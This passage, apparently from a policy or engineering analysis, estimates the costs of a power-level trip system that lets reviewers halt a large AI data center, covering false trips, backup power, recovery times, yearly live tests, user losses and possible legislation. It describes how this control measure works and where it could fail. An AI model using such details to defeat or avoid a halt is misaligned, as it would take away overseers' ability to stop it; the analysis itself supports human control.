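Other methods give similar or higher figures. Epoch AI also estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI site costs $8.5 million per megawatt per year, including financing, maintenance and electricity. At that rate, a site of Atlanta's size would cost about $617,000 an hour. Electricity accounts for about $43,000 of that, and a halt would save most of it.

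The computing could also be worth more than it cost. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber et al., 2026) values an hour on one Nvidia H100 chip at its market rent of $2.40, and tests values from $1 to $4. Atlanta has the computing power of about 769,000 H100s, so an idle hour would lose $1.8 million at that rent. This probably overstates the loss a little, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. Even so, the capital figure is best read as a low estimate, especially for a company racing to finish a model.

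At these hourly rates, if late delivery of the trip system held up Atlanta's opening by a week, the idle capital would cost $92 million, three times as much as equipping 64 new halls like the one in the table. An owner should therefore design the system in from the start and order its breakers with the rest. A hall with two power paths can keep running during a refit, because electricians can convert one side at a time. A hall with one path might have to stop for a day, which would cost about $210,000 in idle capital per 10 MW.

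### What a site saves by leaving out backup power

Backup power costs much more than the trip system. Latitude Media puts diesel generators at about $1 million per megawatt, based on 2025 estimates from the US energy laboratory NREL. At that price, the 93 generators of 2.5 MW each at one Amazon data center in Manassas, Virginia, would cost about $230 million.

UPS equipment might add another $500,000 per megawatt. This figure is assumed, but a rough check supports the $1.5 million total. Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips*, a brokerage newsletter, attributes about 45% of the cost of a data center's power system to backup equipment. CRE Daily reports that power infrastructure makes up 21% of the cost of a new build. Together, these shares imply that backup would cost between $0.8 million and $2.2 million per megawatt. Groww's own figure for the electrical share is twice as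 high, which would double the estimate.

Omitting all backup for the processors, at $1.5 million per megawatt, would save a site of Atlanta's size about $950 million, or 4% of the site's cost. The trip system would cost 3% to 13% of that saving.

The saving from omitting backup generators helps explain why some owners already accept stops, but it doesn't reduce the cost of the trip system, since a site can have a permission signal with or without backup. Spread over 20 years, a generator costs $50,000 a year per megawatt, before fuel, maintenance and interest. On the capital measure, it would have to prevent 58 idle hours a year to pay for itself, and four grid failures with seven-hour recoveries would cause only 28. On the rent measure, it would have to prevent only 17, so buying one makes sense for an owner who values computing that highly.

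Newkirk and colleagues found similarly diminishing returns in a model of AI sites that run on solar panels and batteries. Raising uptime from 90% to 99% was worth about $0.20 per kilowatt-hour in extra computing, and each further nine was worth about a tenth as much as the one before. The value of the computing did not justify the cost of 99.9% uptime at any location. Reliability is unusually expensive at solar sites, so the result does not apply directly to a site on a dependable grid.

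### What false trips would cost

A false trip also loses some training work. If the power goes off without warning, repeating the 16 minutes or so of work since the last checkpoint costs about $150,000 at Atlanta. The ten minutes it takes to restart the training job cost another $90,000. Including the six hours needed to bring the machines back, the total is about $3.5 million.

The three-minute warning would save most of the $150,000, but that is a small part of the total cost. Faster checkpoint loading might not help much either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run in which several power events made every machine unusable. When engineers restarted the job after a failure, restoring the checkpoint took only 11.8% of the time between the failure and the first completed training step.

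The cost of a stop depends mostly on how long it lasts and how soon the chips become obsolete. Each figure below includes the cost of repeating work and restarting the job.

| Useful life of the site | Capital cost per hour | One-hour stop | Six-hour stop | 24-hour stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $917,000 | $1.3 million | $5.9 million | $22.4 million |
| 5 years | $550,000 | $0.8 million | $3.5 million | $13.4 million |
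| 7 years | $393,000 | $0.6 million | $2.5 million | $9.6 million |

To turn these into yearly costs, suppose that Atlanta has 64 halls of 10 MW each, that a false trip in any hall idles the whole site until that hall returns to service, and that the equipment lasts five years. The trip rates are those worked out for the design.

| Arrangement | False trips per year | Yearly cost with six-hour stops | Yearly cost with 24-hour stops |
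|---|---|---|---|
| One two-of-three system for the whole site | 0.005 | $18,000 | $67,000 |
| A two-of-three system in each hall | 0.32 | $1.1 million | $4.3 million |
| A single channel in each hall | 6.4 | $23 million | $86 million |

Using three channels instead of one would cost about $5.5 million more across 64 halls and prevent false trips that cost about $21.5 million a year, so the extra channels would pay for themselves in about three months.

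A single system for the whole site would have the fewest false trips, but a fault that disabled it would leave every hall running when staff needed to stop them. Separate systems cost about $1.1 million more a year in false trips, which is a reasonable price for avoiding that risk. The difference shrinks to less than $100,000 if the software can resume training without the hall that lost power.

Atlanta's single power path adds another cost, because one failed coil would stop a whole row. If each of the 940 coils failed once a century, about nine rows would stop each year. Each stop would force the run to restart, and the restarts would cost about $2.4 million a year in total. Coil failures would cost more than the voting system's false trips, though they would add few interruptions to a run that already has thousands.

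The trip rates assume that 5% of failures have a shared cause, and a recent outage suggests this could be too low. Google Cloud's *Multiple services were experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026) describes a London data center that lost power on October 20, 2026, after an underground cable failed. Two controllers, one active and one in reserve, should have started the generators, but neither did. Both ran the same faulty logic and read the same sensors, which showed voltage on a second supply that workers had disconnected for repairs. If shared causes accounted for 20% of failures in the permission system, its false trips would cost four times as much.

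### How long large sites take to return

The London outage is also evidence that six hours is a realistic length for a stop. The halls were without power for 80 minutes, but restoring most customers' service took 6 hours and 8 minutes. Storage drives had shut down uncleanly, and engineers held back other services while the drives recovered to avoid worsening the damage.

Storage has delayed other recoveries too. On February 14, 2026, a power failure restarted 246 GPU servers at a site run by the AI cloud company Lambda. The servers came back quickly, but the shared storage took much longer. The Norwegian supercomputer Betzy was out of service for 3 days and 20 hours after a power outage in December 2025. Sigma2's *Betzy down due to power outage* (2025) reports trouble restarting Betzy's file system servers. At Atlanta's hourly rate, a stop as long as Betzy's would idle about $51 million of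 capital.

Other research centers have needed about a day to recover. LRZ (2025), a supercomputing center near Munich, shut down all its large machines because of power problems and had everything running again 30 hours later. Purdue RCAC (2026), which runs Purdue University's research computers, restored its last cluster the day after a campus outage. These times include repairs to the power supply, which would seldom be needed after a false trip. A well-prepared site might therefore be running again in six hours, but its owner should plan for some stops of a day or more.

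The permission system could shorten the recovery by warning the storage servers as well as the training software. This change would cost almost nothing, and three minutes should normally be enough for the servers to finish writing and close their files.

Closing the 940 breakers by hand, at two minutes each, would take ten technicians about three of the six hours. A second crew of ten would halve that time, saving up to $860,000 of idle capital for a few thousand dollars in wages.

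### Damage from stopping and restarting

Hardware fails more often after an abrupt loss of power. In older supercomputers, hardware failures were several times as common in the month after an outage as in an ordinary month. Power supplies and circuit boards were affected most, and processors only a little. FAS Research Computing's *Power Loss at MGHPCC* describes a similar case at a Massachusetts computing center. After a cooling failure cut power there, most machines came back soon after the power did, but the rest needed repairs over several days.

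Good figures on how much damage a sudden stop does to modern GPU servers are hard to find. If it ruined equipment worth 0.1% of Atlanta's capital cost, replacing it would cost $24 million, seven times the cost of the idle hours. Most failed parts would probably be cheap power supplies rather than GPUs. The design also idles the processors before the breakers open, which should reduce the strain, but an owner should measure the damage in one hall before relying on that.

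Restoring power carelessly can do more harm than losing it. In May 2017, a British Airways data center lost power, and the airline canceled hundreds of flights. The company said the power "returned in an uncontrolled way causing physical damage" to the servers (Fortune, 2017). According to IT Pro's *British Airways sues data centre supplier for 2017 outage*, Willie Walsh, head of the airline's parent company, blamed an engineer who had switched the supply off by mistake.

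This account comes from a company that later sued its supplier, so it is not independent evidence. The cost of the outage is better documented. The parent company first estimated it at £80 million, including lost revenue (Tadeo and Jasper, 2017, *British Airways Owner Says Data Center Outage Cost £80M*). BTW Media considers £56 million the most defensible figure because the airline recorded that amount in its accounts for extra compensation and baggage claims.

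Closing one row breaker at a time, as the permission design requires, limits the current that flows when power returns and means that a wiring fault would damage at most one row. Staff should check that the supply is stable before they begin. After a power failure in March 2026 at a data center used by the AI cloud company Nebius, a second failure during the recovery prolonged the outage, according to Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026).

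Cooling has to keep running after the processors stop, especially if a stuck breaker leaves some of them on. Google Cloud (2026) reports that in July 2026, a three-millisecond voltage dip disabled a cooling controller at a data center in the Netherlands, and the pumps did not restart. Most servers stayed on, and about two hours later the hall had reached 44°C and four storage units failed from overheating. Services took almost 15 hours to recover fully. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Time Meeting 9-02-2025* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which a faulty UPS stopped every chiller and water pump. A small battery supply for the pump controls, like the temporary one staff installed at the Dutch site, would cost very little compared with either outage.

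### The yearly live test

Letting the permission expire once a year to test the full system would cost a site of Atlanta's size about $3.4 million if recovery took six hours. That is three times the expected yearly cost of false trips in 64 halls. Testing one hall at a time would let the rest of the site keep working, but it would not reduce the cost of the idle hours.

An owner can save more by testing during maintenance that stops the site anyway. If the test added only one hour to that shutdown, it would cost $550,000. The same test could also serve as the drill in which the review group refuses permission, so the site would stop only once for both.

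Tests carry risk. The London site had only one working supply on October 20 because a routine generator test six days earlier had revealed problems, and workers had disconnected the other supply to fix them. The company still responded with more testing. By October 26 it had transferred the site's full load to the generators, and its staff now practice the emergency procedure twice per shift. Large operators will evidently pay for live tests once they have seen the damage an untested fault can do.

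### When people depend on the model

Stopping a model that people use every day can cost far more than the idle chips. As an illustration, suppose that a company earns $10 billion a year from a model and a six-hour stop takes it away from everyone:

- The company loses up to $7 million in revenue.
- Half its revenue comes from businesses whose contracts promise a 10% credit on the monthly bill if availability falls below 99.9%. Six hours is 0.8% of a month, so the company owes them about $42 million.
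- Ten million people are using the model for work, and each loses 15 minutes of work worth $40 an hour. Together they lose $100 million.

The total is about $150 million, or 45 times the idle capital at Atlanta. Users bear two-thirds of it, so a company that counted only its own losses would spend too little on preventing false trips. The estimate leaves out harm to patients or anyone else who needs an answer urgently.

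*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) quotes an average cost to a single business of $1.85 million an hour for a high-impact outage. The figure comes from New Relic, which sells software for monitoring computer systems and benefits from a high number. At that rate, a six-hour outage would cost ten businesses $111 million. The London outage affected HSBC, Lloyds Bank and Royal Mail, among others.

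Spare capacity elsewhere prevents most of this loss. In the earlier case of five sites at 85% of capacity, the remaining four can handle all but 6% of requests. Users would then lose about $6 million of working time instead of $100 million. Real failovers can go worse than this estimate. In London, the sudden extra demand overloaded neighboring data centers, and automatic failover took up to 95 minutes to begin for some databases.

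A company could instead reserve some sites for training and put the permission signal only there. A false trip would then leave capital idle and lose work, but no customer would notice. But owners want flexible sites. Microsoft built its Fairwater network to move different kinds of AI work among sites, to keep as few GPUs idle as possible. If a strict separation reduced Atlanta's use by 1%, it would waste $48 million of capital a year, far more than the false trips would.

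A looser rule would cost less by letting the site serve users as long as other sites had the capacity to take over within the three-minute warning. The stronger reason to keep some sites only for training is that officials, and the company itself, would be more willing to halt a site that no hospital or bank was using.

### Would a company do this alone?

A company that adopted the design by itself would carry costs that its rivals avoid. For a site of Atlanta's size, the yearly bill might look like this:

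| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| New equipment for 64 halls, spread over five years | $6.1 million |
| False trips, with two-of-three systems | $1.1 million |
| One six-hour live test | $3.4 million |
| Upkeep and monthly reviews (assumed) | $3 million |
| Total | $13.6 million |

That is about 0.3% of the $4.8 billion of capital the site uses up each year, or 0.6% if every stop lasted 24 hours, so a rival would gain little from avoiding the expense. Customers might still prefer a rival whose contracts did not carry the risk of a halt, and losing even a few large customers could cost more than the whole system.

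Using the switch for its real purpose would cost much more. A 30-day halt at Atlanta would idle about $400 million of capital, or $1.3 billion of computing at market rents, while competitors kept training. Cost is therefore a weak reason not to install the equipment, but a strong reason to doubt that a company would use it voluntarily.

A common rule would remove much of that disadvantage by requiring the same equipment, tests and review of every large developer. It could also lower the price, because suppliers could sell one standard design instead of engineering each site separately. Legislators could exempt ordered halts from contract penalties. This would save the company in the example $42 million per stop, but its customers would bear that loss.

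Current bills in Congress would not create such a rule. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in September 2026, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling AI agents, according to McEachran's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). That could lead to a shared technical standard if the institute chose to cover power circuits as well as software.

The rule would have to specify when a site must halt as well as what equipment it needs. If each company could decide for itself when to halt, the one that stopped first would lose the most. A rule limited to the United States would also put American companies at a disadvantage to foreign ones during a long halt. The yearly running cost is small enough for one country to impose alone, but a month-long halt would be much easier to sustain if other countries with large AI sites agreed to the same conditions.
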